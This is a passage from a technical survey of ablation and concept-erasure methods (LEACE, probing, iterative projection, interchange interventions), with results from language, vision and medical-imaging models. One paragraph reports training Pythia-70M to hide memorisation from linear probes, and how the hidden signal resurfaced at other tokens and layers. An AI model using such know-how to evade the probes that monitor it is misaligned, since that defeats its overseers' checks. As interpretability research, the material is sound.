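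The table shows probe accuracy in percent at one middle layer of each model. Guessing would give about 9%, and every probe scored 100% before the deletion.

| Model | Fixed probe, language directions deleted | New probe, language directions deleted | Fixed probe, ten main directions of variation deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 100.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 100.0 | 18.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 100.0 | 29.1 |
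| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |

New probes never fell below 99.7% accuracy at any layer, subspace size or strength the researchers tried. Deleting ten random directions left the fixed probes at 100%, but deleting the main directions of variation, found without language labels, lowered their accuracy about as much as deleting the language directions. A fixed probe can therefore fail even if the deletion wasn't aimed at the feature.

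These results are consistent with the theorem behind LEACE. The researchers deleted all ten directions along which eleven averages can differ, so no linear probe trained on the same MATH problems could beat a constant guess. But the new probes must be using differences between languages on MGSM that lie outside the ten MATH directions.

One possible reason is the change of corpus, since MGSM has easier problems and professional translations, whereas the MATH problems were machine-translated. Another possible reason is sampling error, because averages from a limited number of problems are never exact. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calculates that the squared size of the difference left on new data is proportional to the number of activations divided by the number of examples used to fit the eraser.

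In that paper's tests on CelebA, however, sampling error had a small effect. After LEACE, linear probes on new photographs from the same collection reached AUCs of just 0.538 to 0.554. This suggests that the change of corpus matters more than sampling error for the language results, although the comparison is rough because the CelebA features had only two values and the representations were smaller.

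Punglia and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between two translations of the same problem lies in the language subspace. In the middle layers where this share was lowest, it was 42% to 59% on held-out MATH problems and 24% to 45% on MGSM. They used twice as many problems to find the subspace for the MGSM test, which should have improved the fit. So the subspace fits MGSM less well, which probably explains much of the information's survival. Training probes on the held-out MATH problems would test this directly, but the researchers report no such comparison.

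If a researcher deleted these directions and then measured performance on MGSM, a probe could still fully read the language during that test. It therefore makes sense to train and test the new probe on the same kind of data as the performance test.

In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, weakening the language subspace in the middle layers and strengthening it in the later ones reduced the share of answers in the right language from 99.8% to 80.6%. The model's output can therefore depend on this subspace, even though the model also represents language elsewhere.

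### Which classifier to refit, and where

A newly trained linear probe can only detect linearly readable information. In the CelebA tests, linear probes stayed close to chance on new photographs after LEACE, but small nonlinear networks reached AUCs of 0.863 to 0.903. Because the result depends on the probe, a sensible choice is one about as powerful as the part of the network that comes after the deletion. A linear probe is enough if that part is just a linear readout, but if several layers follow, the check should include a nonlinear probe.

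The type of classifier matters just as much when researchers refit a readout for the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also used chest X-rays in which the label was a collapsed lung and the feature was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. A tube was visible in 39% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. After LEACE removed the feature, the AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 for a refitted linear readout, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 for a refitted nonlinear one. The representation still contained most of the information about collapsed lungs, but in a form that the linear readout couldn't use.

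Fixed and refitted readouts can also respond differently to the same change in a representation. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how twelve image networks represent the number of dots in a picture and the proportion of dots that are white. They distorted the representations to change the angle between the subspaces for these two quantities by up to 15 degrees in either direction. Refitted readouts recovered both quantities about equally well at every angle. But when the researchers deleted one quantity's subspace and kept the readout for the other quantity fixed, the deletion harmed that readout less at larger angles, which the accuracy of the refitted readouts would not have predicted.

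Checking only the layer where information was deleted can also miss its return in later layers. Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on all later layers. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal. The drop was 17 to 46 points when they removed it from a layer in the second half of the network. BERT's later layers can evidently make much of the information linearly readable again, so it is worth training probes there too.

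### Retraining more of the network

Researchers sometimes go further and retrain the later layers, or the whole network, with the deletion in place. Suppose the representation is (y, a, b), where a and b are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and y = a × b. The original network reads y directly. Deleting the first number leaves (0, a, b), and a new linear readout fails because a and b each average zero whether y is 1 or −1. But retrained later layers can learn to multiply a by b and recover y.

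If the original representation is (y, 0, 0), deleting the first number leaves nothing to recover y from, so retraining only the later layers can't help. But retraining the whole network can restore full performance, because the earlier layers still receive the input and can learn to encode y in the second number. This can happen even though the original network had no second copy of y.

| What researchers retrain | Question it answers |
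|---|---|
| a linear readout | Does the altered representation still contain information that a linear classifier can use? |
| the later layers | Could the rest of the network learn the task from the altered representation? |
| the whole network | Could the network learn the task without the deleted part? |

None of these tests measures what the original network relied on, because retraining can create a way of classifying inputs that the original never used. To measure the original network's reliance, researchers have to leave its weights unchanged.

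Retraining can also raise performance for reasons unrelated to the deletion. In one control, Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from BERT's representations, gave the model the correct part of speech, and retrained the final layer. Word accuracy rose to 97%, above the original 94%. Giving the same extra input to the intact representations also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the restored model should be compared with about 97% or 98% rather than 94%.

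Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, retrained whole image classifiers. They sorted each network's weights by size into ten equal groups, fixed one group at zero, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the training data. They call each weight a "neuron", although it is a single connection. The networks recovered from losing any group except the largest weights, and sometimes performed better than before.

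Recovery doesn't mean that the original network didn't use the missing weights. Chen and colleagues added a small constant to the second-largest tenth of the weights in one network, without retraining it, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 14.7 points, compared with 6.3 points when they changed randomly chosen weights. The trained network depended on the values of those weights, but it could learn to do without them after they were removed.

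Failure to recover is also hard to interpret. The two bigger networks stayed near chance on CIFAR-10, even with retraining, after losing the largest tenth of their weights. The abstract gives a much smaller lasting loss, 10% to 20%. When the researchers removed weights in narrower size ranges, most of the lasting damage came from those around the top 0.1%. They caution that removing and freezing the largest weights also takes away much of the network's capacity, so the failure may not mean that those weights held irreplaceable information. They don't report how much the results varied between runs.

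In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tracked where a concept goes during retraining. They used DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, trained to find names in text, and deleted the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how many of its findings are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes of retraining. Neurons in earlier layers now represented place names, and many of the neurons that took over had originally responded to similar concepts. The drop in F1 before retraining shows that the network couldn't yet use these neurons to make up for the deleted ones.

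However, deleting half of a network's neurons is a drastic change, so some of the collapse may have had little to do with place names. In another model, DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues found that deleting random neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while deleting the same number of place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385.

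## Why a drop in AUC can have several causes

Even if deleting a feature lowers the AUC by more than any control deletion does, and a new probe can no longer recover the feature, the classifier may not have used it. The deletion may also have removed other information the classifier used, such as signs of the disease.

Sharma designed the study of retinal and chest X-ray models around the problem that a drop in AUC can have several causes. Deleting the directions for age and sex lowered the AUC of a refitted linear readout in all 12 combinations of model, disease and dataset.

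Sharma considers two explanations for a drop in AUC. The readout may use age or sex because they happen to predict the disease in this dataset, which Sharma calls a *shortcut*. Or the disease may change the image in some of the same ways ageing does, which Sharma calls an *overlap*. For example, glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, so deleting the age direction could delete some of the evidence for glaucoma.

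### Comparing patients of the same age and sex

A shortcut through age helps only if age predicts the disease. In a group where the sick and the healthy are equally old, deleting a shortcut should cost nothing, while deleting an overlap should still lower the AUC. Sharma builds such a group and tests it as follows:

1. Take the diseased cases in random order and pair each with an unused healthy case of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
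2. Train a readout on the pairs, delete age and sex, train a new readout and measure the drop.
3. Repeat step 2 with shuffled ages and sexes, and subtract the average drop.

excess drop = drop on matched cases − average drop with shuffled ages and sexes

For example, one chest X-ray model's AUC on age-matched patients fell by 0.0096 when Sharma deleted age and sex and by 0.0016 when Sharma shuffled them, so the excess drop from deletion was 0.0080. A single matching can give an unrepresentative result, so Sharma averages over 20 random matchings with 20 shuffles each. Each row of the table gives the results for three models.

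| Disease and dataset | Age-matched pairs | Drop, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 79 | 0.057, 0.090, 0.032 | −0.017, −0.003, −0.010 | not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 316 | 0.022, 0.008, 0.021 | 0.008, −0.001, 0.003 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Enlarged heart, NIH | 1,496 | 0.016, 0.026, 0.023 | 0.002, 0.006, 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
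| Fluid around the lungs, NIH | 3,033 | 0.013, 0.022, 0.016 | within 0.001 of zero | within 0.001 of zero |

PAPILA is a small set of retinal photographs in which the healthy people are younger than the patients. The drops in AUC are largest on this dataset, and they disappear when the two groups are matched on age. Readouts trained on the matched eyes still detect glaucoma with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80, while age and sex alone give 0.44, so the models pick up signs of glaucoma beyond age.

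Matching on age alone leaves a small but consistent excess in four cases, one for glaucoma on ODIR-5K and all three for enlarged hearts. The deletion also removed sex, which age matching doesn't balance, and when Sharma matched on sex as well, the excess disappeared in all four. Without that second match, the excess could be mistaken for evidence that an enlarged heart looks like ageing.

Sharma also used a simpler check, measuring the drop in AUC within three age bands, because an overlap should lower the AUC even among people of similar age. A shortcut through sex also lowers it within the bands, since each band contains both sexes. For one model on ODIR-5K, 0.018 of the drop of 0.022 arose within the bands, but this check alone would not have shown whether the cause was an overlap or the shortcut.

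### Checking the test on known answers

To check the test, Sharma built cases with known answers from the ODIR-5K representations. In one, Sharma kept every glaucoma eye but chose younger healthy people, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. The drop in AUC for one model nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the age-matched excess barely changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, so matching removed the extra confounding.

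In another experiment, Sharma created an overlap by shifting the representation of every diseased eye half a standard deviation along the age direction. Deleting age and sex then lowered the AUC by 0.125 across all patients, but the excess after matching was only 0.007. Sharma attributes this to the refitted readout rebuilding much of the deleted signal from other, correlated directions.

This can only be part of the explanation, because a shift exactly along a deleted direction leaves nothing to rebuild. The deletion must have missed some of the shift. That is plausible because Sharma planted the shift along the age direction of the full dataset, but deleted a direction recomputed from the matched eyes, which are less than a tenth as many. The same shift planted in a chest X-ray model, where the matched set is larger and age is easier to read, gave an excess of 0.024 out of a drop of 0.075.

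The test can miss overlaps. When Sharma defined the disease by a patient's position along the age direction, the test found no excess. It can also report overlaps that don't exist. With an artificial disease that depended on age purely as a shortcut, it reported an overlap in three of six trials for one model, with excesses of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the smallest excess the test can resolve.

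That limit comes from ODIR-5K and is too optimistic for PAPILA. With 79 pairs, the excess for one model ranged from −0.041 to 0.006 across matchings. At an earlier layer of another model, the 95% interval for the matched change in AUC extended about 0.03 in each direction. The PAPILA result makes an overlap as large as the original drop of 0.090 unlikely but can't exclude one of 0.01 or 0.02.

### When the age direction contains the disease

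There is a third explanation, which matching doesn't separate from a shortcut. In PAPILA, 6% to 7% of the eyes of people under 60 have glaucoma, compared with 42% to 47% at 70 and above. The average old eye therefore differs from the average young eye partly because it is more often diseased. If age and disease have separate, additive effects on the representation, then

average(old) − average(young) = effect of age + (disease rate in old − disease rate in young) × effect of disease

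Projecting out this difference removes some of the disease signal, even if the readout ignores age and glaucoma looks nothing like ageing. Because the two disease rates are nearly equal in a matched group, the last term and the drop in AUC almost disappear there, so Sharma's test would indicate a shortcut.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that a linear eraser can't avoid this problem if it equalises the overall group averages. In the paper's chest X-rays, the label is a collapsed lung and the feature is a chest tube. 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, and 11% of those without. Suppose a score averages m₁ for collapsed lungs and m₀ for healthy ones, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88m₁ + 0.12m₀ for images with a tube and 0.11m₁ + 0.89m₀ for images without. The difference is 0.77(m₁ − m₀), so the two averages are equal only if m₁ = m₀, which means the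 score no longer separates collapsed lungs from healthy ones on average.

LEACE makes the two averages equal, so a score that keeps some information about collapsed lungs has to lower its values for patients with a tube. The paper works out the effect on the AUC for Gaussian scores. If d' is the separation between collapsed and healthy lungs within each tube group, then comparisons of a collapsed lung with a tube against a healthy lung without one have

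AUC = Φ((1 − 0.77)d' / √2)

For d' = 2, this AUC is 0.63 instead of 0.92. Such comparisons make up 39% of all pairs in this dataset, so the total AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.81. A classifier that never used the tube would therefore show a drop of 0.11.

In the actual experiment, the refitted linear readout's AUC dropped by 0.176, and 73% of that drop came from pairs where only one patient had a tube. When the researchers instead deleted only the directions along which patients with the same diagnosis differ by tube, the drop shrank to 0.042. Some of the remaining drop may be due to reliance on tubes, since the intact readout's scores tracked tubes more closely than a perfect diagnosis would.

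Deletion within each diagnosis is a cleaner test of reliance, but it needs enough cases of every combination of tube and diagnosis. Only about 100 X-rays with a tube and no collapsed lung were available for fitting the eraser. Neither method hid tubes completely. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest attack could still detect a tube with an AUC of about 0.77 after either deletion, compared with 0.87 before.

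One way to check whether the PAPILA readouts use age is to compare their scores with age among healthy eyes, where differences in disease can't explain why older people score higher. Sharma found rank correlations between age and glaucoma score of 0.26 to 0.30 in healthy PAPILA eyes, and 0.07 to 0.11 in ODIR-5K. These correlations support an age shortcut in PAPILA and give weaker evidence for one in ODIR-5K.

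Even in PAPILA, the shortcut may involve something that correlates with age. An ophthalmologist reviewed the ten healthy eyes with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. The high-scoring people were 15 years older on average and had similar optic discs, but their photographs were also of worse quality. Matching doesn't control for image quality or the camera.

### What the size of the drop misses

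A small neural network could still predict age from the representations after Sharma's linear deletions. With representations from RETFound, a model trained on retinal photographs, the network's AUC for identifying ODIR-5K patients aged 60 or over was 0.722 before deletion, 0.715 after projection and 0.721 after LEACE, although linear probes were at chance after deletion. The drop in a linear readout's AUC therefore shows the effect of removing linearly readable age information, and a nonlinear readout may lose less. When Sharma used a nonlinear readout to detect glaucoma from these representations, deleting age and sex raised its AUC by 0.004, although the same deletion had lowered the linear readout's AUC by 0.022.

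The drop can also stay about the same while a model comes to depend more on age. Sharma fine-tuned the last layers of RETFound on PAPILA. The correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, with almost no change in AUC. Deleting age and sex from the new representations lowered AUC by about 0.041, compared with 0.044 at the last layer of the original model.

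Conversely, a small drop in AUC can hide a large change in who gets misdiagnosed. Askari and Golnari (*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, 2026) used LEACE to remove age, sex and race from two chest X-ray models, then retrained the disease classifiers. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. But before the removal, one model called sick patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Afterwards, the gap was 5.4 points. In the other model, it shrank from 13.6 to 10.1 points. These figures are averages of three training runs, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

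In the same study, Askari and Golnari tested whether strongly encoded demographics also make patients easier to identify as part of the training data, a privacy risk known as *leakage*. They trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each patient's scores from classifiers trained with and without that patient. They then checked whether leakage was greater for patients whose age, sex or race a probe identified more confidently.

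How strongly a model encodes a feature is no better a guide to leakage than to reliance. In all 72 tests on one dataset, the correlation between encoding strength and leakage was at most 0.035 in size. In a second dataset, six of 28 tests fell outside the range that the researchers had set as negligible, and in those six, leakage was lower for patients whose age was more strongly encoded. Removing demographics left leakage almost unchanged, with the attack's AUC going from 0.694 to 0.695 for one linear classifier. A bigger classifier on the same representations had an attack AUC of 0.907 but diagnosed no better.

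### A probe that takes the disease with it

Deleting a probe's direction can also remove information about the label, as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* showed in 2022. The paper assumes conditions that should favour the probe, with the feature and the label in separate activations and the feature's activations alone sufficient to classify it perfectly. Even then, the probe gives weight to the label's activations if the label predicts the feature in the cases nearest the probe's boundary.

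The proof concerns probes that maximise the *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest case. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training continues long enough. In this example, one activation represents disease and the other represents age.

| Group | Share of patients | (disease, age) | After deleting the age probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
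| old, glaucoma | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| old, healthy | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| young, healthy | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| young, glaucoma | 5% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that uses only the age activation and a probe along the direction (1, 1) both classify everyone correctly, but the second has a larger margin (1.41 rather than 1), so training selects it. Deleting that direction leaves the two largest groups with identical representations. The AUC of a glaucoma readout that uses only the disease activation then falls from 1.0 to 0.60, even though the readout never used age.

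Iterative projection makes the damage worse by deleting further probe directions, and the paper proves that it can eventually destroy everything in the representation. To test this on real text, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which the feature never varied, so that the classifiers couldn't learn to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the feature was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever this feature was correlated with the label in the data used for the removal, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on those words.

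Stopping the projections early isn't safe either, because in a synthetic task the first few made the classifier more sensitive to the feature. Each projection mixed the feature's activations with the label's. The paper recommends testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the feature. A drop in that classifier's AUC measures side damage directly, which random directions and shuffled labels can't do because they have no particular link to the label.

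Later methods solve part of the problem. The difference of class means doesn't depend on the few cases near a boundary. In the table, this difference points along (2, 3), and projecting it out leaves the glaucoma readout's AUC at 1.0. LEACE also starts from class means. But both methods can still remove evidence for a label that is strongly associated with the feature, as in the chest tube example.

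### Features that share a direction

Side damage can occur even when the feature and the label are statistically independent. A network with more features than activations has to store some of them in overlapping directions. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in small networks that compress 16 independent features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one axis, so that axis stores only the difference between them.

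Projecting out B's direction reduced the AUC for detecting B from 0.85 to 0.50, as intended. But the mean squared error in reconstructing A rose from 0.020 to 0.046. Always predicting that A is absent would give an error of 0.041, so the projection had destroyed A as well. LEACE did nearly as much damage, with an error of 0.044. Turning down the output for B instead left A's error unchanged, because it didn't alter the shared representation.

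Projecting out B orthogonally leaves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of A's length, where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. That is 80% for a cosine of 0.6 and 44% for 0.9. A non-orthogonal projection can remove B and keep all of A unless the two lie on the same axis, but Samanta and colleagues prove that doing so must stretch some representations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). For a cosine of 0.99 that factor is about 7, which could greatly magnify noise.

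This geometry was imposed, but it can also arise in training. When the encoder learned its own directions, A and B ended up almost opposite in 13 of 240 networks, and in 116 of 240 after a change that made the two features rarely occur together. That change also altered how often each feature appeared, so co-occurrence may not be the only cause. If large networks behave the same way, deleting one feature could make it harder to detect another that rarely appears with it, even though the network never uses either to compute the other.

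### Switching on a dormant path

Replacing a feature's value can affect the output through a path the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes the activations (x, 0, x), and outputs the third minus twice the second. The output is always x. The network ignores the first activation, and the second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but never varies.

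The intervention replaces an input's coefficient along (1, −1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines these two activations, with the coefficient from another input. The table shows the result for x = 1 when the other input is 5, and the effect of deleting parts of the representation.

| Change | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| swap the first activation | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
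| swap the second activation | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| swap along the mixed direction | (3, −2, 1) | 5 |
| delete the mixed direction | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0 |
| delete the first two activations | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Swapping along the mixed direction changes the output to 5, as if the network had received the other input. The ignored activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers that difference to the dormant activation. It doesn't change the third activation, which the network normally uses. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the mixed direction carries the network's information about x.

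Deletion can have the same problem. Deleting the mixed direction makes the output zero for every input, which would reduce an AUC of 1.0 to 0.5. This is less likely in a typical ablation because researchers choose the direction differently. Swapping experiments often search for the direction with the strongest effect on the output, which favours mixtures of this kind. A difference of means, by contrast, gives the second activation no weight because that activation is zero for every input. Researchers can also delete all the activations in a suspicious mixture, as in the last row, whereas swapping in another input's value always puts new information into the network. An ablation that searches for the most damaging direction loses much of this protection.

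Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They searched inside one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model choose the other name. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the reduction was 13.5%. Swapping all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference instead. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with reductions of 141% for the whole direction and 128% for the usable part. (A reduction above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name.)

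In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that natural inputs vary partly along directions that the next step ignores, so a correct direction will often have an ignored part too. They also point out that the swap in the MLP layer flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. The best direction in the residual stream flipped 74.8%.

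Their main counterexample is weaker. In the toy network, they take the direction of the third activation, which carries the information, and keep only the part that affects the output. This part has length less than 1, so swapping along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, and the correct direction appears to fail the check. If we rescale the part to length 1, as they say the original code does, the swap gives the full 5. The mixed direction then passes too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check distinguishes correct directions from misleading ones.

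## Where the remaining accuracy can come from

A classifier can still beat chance after losing a feature, even if it has no backup for that feature. An ablation removes one kind of information, and the AUC would fall to 0.5 only if no other useful information remained. In the table of six eyes, deleting age left an AUC of 0.67, all of it from disc damage. The network had no second copy of age and no other way to work it out.

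Sometimes ablation leaves almost no accuracy. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports that projecting the value of the sum out of one decoder layer reduced a language model's accuracy at adding two numbers from 100% to 0.13%, while removing random directions left it at 100%. Only completely correct answers counted, so the model's wrong answers may still have been close, but it had no intact second source for the sum.

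When performance does survive, there are at least six possible sources, and several can be at work at once.

| Source of the remaining AUC | What it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete removal | A new probe at the ablated layer recovers a weakened form of the feature | Fit the eraser again with more data or a better method, and see if the AUC falls further |
| Independent evidence for the label | The classifier still ranks cases correctly when they all have the same value of the feature | Compute the remaining AUC on cases matched on the feature |
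| A second copy in the same layer | A new probe at the ablated layer recovers the feature about as well as before | Erase everything about the feature that a new probe can find in that layer |
| A copy at another token or layer | New probes fail at the place of the cut and succeed elsewhere | Cut at all tokens, then at all layers |
| Recomputation from the input | New probes fail just after the cut and succeed some layers later | Repeat the cut in later layers, or block their access to the input |
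| Compensation by later components | A later component contributes more to the right answer after the cut than before | Hold later components at their normal output and repeat the cut |

### Other evidence or another copy

The classifier can do without age if the remaining AUC comes from independent evidence, such as disc damage. If the remaining AUC comes from another copy of age, the classifier is still using age and the ablation has failed to show it.

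The AUC alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose disc damage and age each separate glaucoma patients from healthy people with a d' of 1, and are independent of each other within each group. A classifier that adds them has an AUC of Φ(1) = 0.841, and deleting age lowers it to 0.760. Another classifier that ignores the disc and adds two identical copies of age has an AUC of 0.760, and deleting one copy doesn't change it.

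| What the classifier uses | Clean AUC | Remaining AUC | Remaining AUC among patients of the same age |
|---|---|---|---|
| disc damage and age | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| two copies of age | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.5 |

The last column distinguishes them. A copy of age gives patients of the same age the same score, so any ability to rank those patients must come from something else.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found a real case in which other evidence hid a strong reliance. (This is Mohammed Nayeem Khan, not the Khan of the emotion study.) They examined Laya, a text classifier that chooses between options, each with a short name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. A version they had trained further got 86.4% of 951 questions right. It got 83.8% without the descriptions and 85.3% with letters in place of the names. Taken alone, these small drops suggest that neither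 the names nor the descriptions matter much.

The researchers then moved each name onto another option's description. The model chose the option with the right name on 58.8% of the questions and the one with the right description on 33.1%. It had relied heavily on names, and the descriptions had kept accuracy up when the names were missing.

They also found how the names influence the answers. Laya calculates each option's score from a marker token in front of it. On a sample of 320 questions, they blocked each marker from attending to its option's name in four of the 28 layers. With misplaced names, the share of answers that followed the name fell from 67% to 16%. Accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Ordinary test questions couldn't reveal the names' loss of influence, because their names and descriptions agreed. The equivalent for glaucoma would be to test the classifier on young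 patients with the disease and old patients without it.

In one of the four sets of questions, each description repeats the option's name, so the description is partly a second copy of the name and partly other evidence. The questions are also synthetic, and all the models share one design.

### Copies that contribute before the damage

A second copy of a feature may contribute to the score all along, or only after the first is deleted. If a readout adds two copies of age, each supplies half of age's effect on the score. If the readout uses one copy and a later component switches to the other when the first is missing, the second contributes nothing until then. Deleting the first copy may leave the AUC unchanged in both cases. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by deleting only the second copy from the intact network. The score gap between old and young patients then halves if the readout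 adds the copies, and stays the same if the second copy is a spare.

Tigges and colleagues found two copies that both contribute. They gave a language model short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of the two feels. They then swapped in activations from a story with the opposite preference:

| Activations replaced | Fall in the model's preference for the right mood |
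|---|---|
| the words before the comma | 38% |
| the comma | 37% |
| both | 75% |

The effects of replacing each copy alone add up to the effect of replacing both, as expected if the model was already using both copies. Replacing a spare copy alone would have had no effect. But the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, so later heads couldn't shift their attention from one copy to the other. The test would therefore have missed a backup that works this way.

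How much a model relies on each copy can also depend on the input. In stories that used full stops, replacing the full stop had 29% as much effect as replacing the phrase before it. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase, replacing the full stop had 115% as much effect. Ablating the phrase alone would therefore look more damaging on short texts than on long ones.

A contribution can also be too weak to change many answers until something else fails. Nayeem Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples in which some of the names were meaningless or misplaced. It followed a misplaced name on only 10.9% of the questions. When the researchers blocked its access to the descriptions, that figure rose to between 56% and 58%, both in this model and in a second one trained the same way. Blocking the name route in the first model lowered name-following from 11.2% to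 4.7%, so the route was already active but the descriptions had outweighed it. Researchers should therefore check whether a route already affects the scores before calling it a spare.

### Leftovers in the ablated layer

A classifier that works directly on the ablated representation cannot draw on other tokens or later layers. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), five language models turned each text into a single vector, and classifiers used these vectors to sort the texts into tiers by state of mind. Removing the main direction for state of mind lowered the F1 score by only 0.03 to 0.07, from starting values between 0.57 and 0.73. The remaining performance must come from other directions in the same vector, which might hold a remnant of the deleted direction, a second copy, or other evidence for the tier.

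Complete linear erasure with LEACE would narrow down the possible sources of the remaining accuracy, because it removes every linearly readable copy of the feature in the layer. If a new linear probe then fails on new data, the remaining accuracy cannot come from a linear remnant or a second linear copy.

Accuracy far below chance also shows that information about the feature remains. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small language model, Pythia-70M, to hide the difference between memorised texts, such as a software licence, and paraphrases of them. At the last layer, a new probe classified every new text wrongly. Reversing its answers makes it perfect, so its accuracy of 0% does not mean that the difference was erased. Likewise, an AUC of 0.1 is as informative about a feature as one of 0.9.

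Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. This measure can exceed 0.5 by chance, so it needs to be compared with the scores from shuffled labels. On their small set of texts, the best of five layers scored 0.929 or more with shuffled labels about one time in 20.

Another way to look for a second copy of a feature is to compare the drop in accuracy from deleting one direction with the drop from replacing the entire activation at the same tokens. When Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction at the commas in film reviews, accuracy fell by 18 points. When they replaced the commas' entire activations with an average, it fell by 19. If the commas had held another useful copy of sentiment in other directions, the full replacement should have reduced accuracy by clearly more. The accuracy remaining after the comma ablation must therefore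 come mostly from other tokens.

The emotion study by Khan and colleagues does not establish where the remaining accuracy comes from. Probes that used only a text's scores on eight emotion directions identified the sentiment of tweets with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. But removing the emotion subspace lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing a random subspace of the same size. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

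Probes on the full representation did better than probes on the emotion scores, so the same layer contains sentiment information outside the emotion subspace. But the researchers changed only the text's own tokens, at one layer, so the prompt's tokens and the later layers could also have kept performance up.

### Copies at other tokens

Ablating a feature at the token where the network gives its answer can miss copies of that feature at other tokens. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Ministral 3, a three-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. In each task, the model saw nine pictures from three classes, with invented labels such as "Rud", and had to label a tenth. It got 82.4% of the tasks right. The model predicts each label at the colon just before it.

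The researchers found a subspace in layer 16 in which pictures of the same class lie close together, and removed its 15 main dimensions:

| Where they removed the dimensions | Change in accuracy (points) | Change with 128 random dimensions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| all tokens | −12.9 | −1.9 |
| only the colons | −0.9 | 0.0 |

The difference was similar with two, four or five pictures per class. Someone who ablated only the colons, the obvious place to look, would conclude that the model hardly uses this subspace. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that later layers copy the information back to the colon from other text tokens, but they didn't trace the copying.

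Even after the directions were deleted at all tokens, the model was right about 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. One plausible source of this accuracy is the picture tokens, which contain similar class information in directions almost perpendicular to the deleted ones. Removing those directions one layer earlier lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Later layers could retrieve the class information from the picture tokens again, and part of the 70% would then come from this other copy.

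Rupa and Andy ran into the same problem when they trained Pythia-70M to hide memorisation at the last token of each text. A new linear probe on the average of all tokens still detected it with 91% to 96% accuracy in the middle layers. When they trained the model to hide it in the average as well, the probe's accuracy fell to 55% at one middle layer but still reached 93% at the deepest layer.

### Features that return in later layers

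Later layers can also rebuild a feature after it has been erased at every token. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the information used to rebuild the feature must have survived the erasure in some form, even if no probe could find it. "Recomputation from the input" here means recomputation from information about the input that the eraser did not remove.

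Experiments by Elazar and colleagues suggest that one of these traces can be a word's identity. When they deleted information about a word's part of speech from an early layer of BERT, later layers recovered most of it as long as BERT could see the word. When they hid the word and deleted its part of speech at the second layer, probes in later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy. Without the deletion, a probe at the end of the network reached 84%, and always guessing the most common category would give 32%. BERT probably uses the identity of a visible word to work out its part of speech again, which it can't do for a hidden one.

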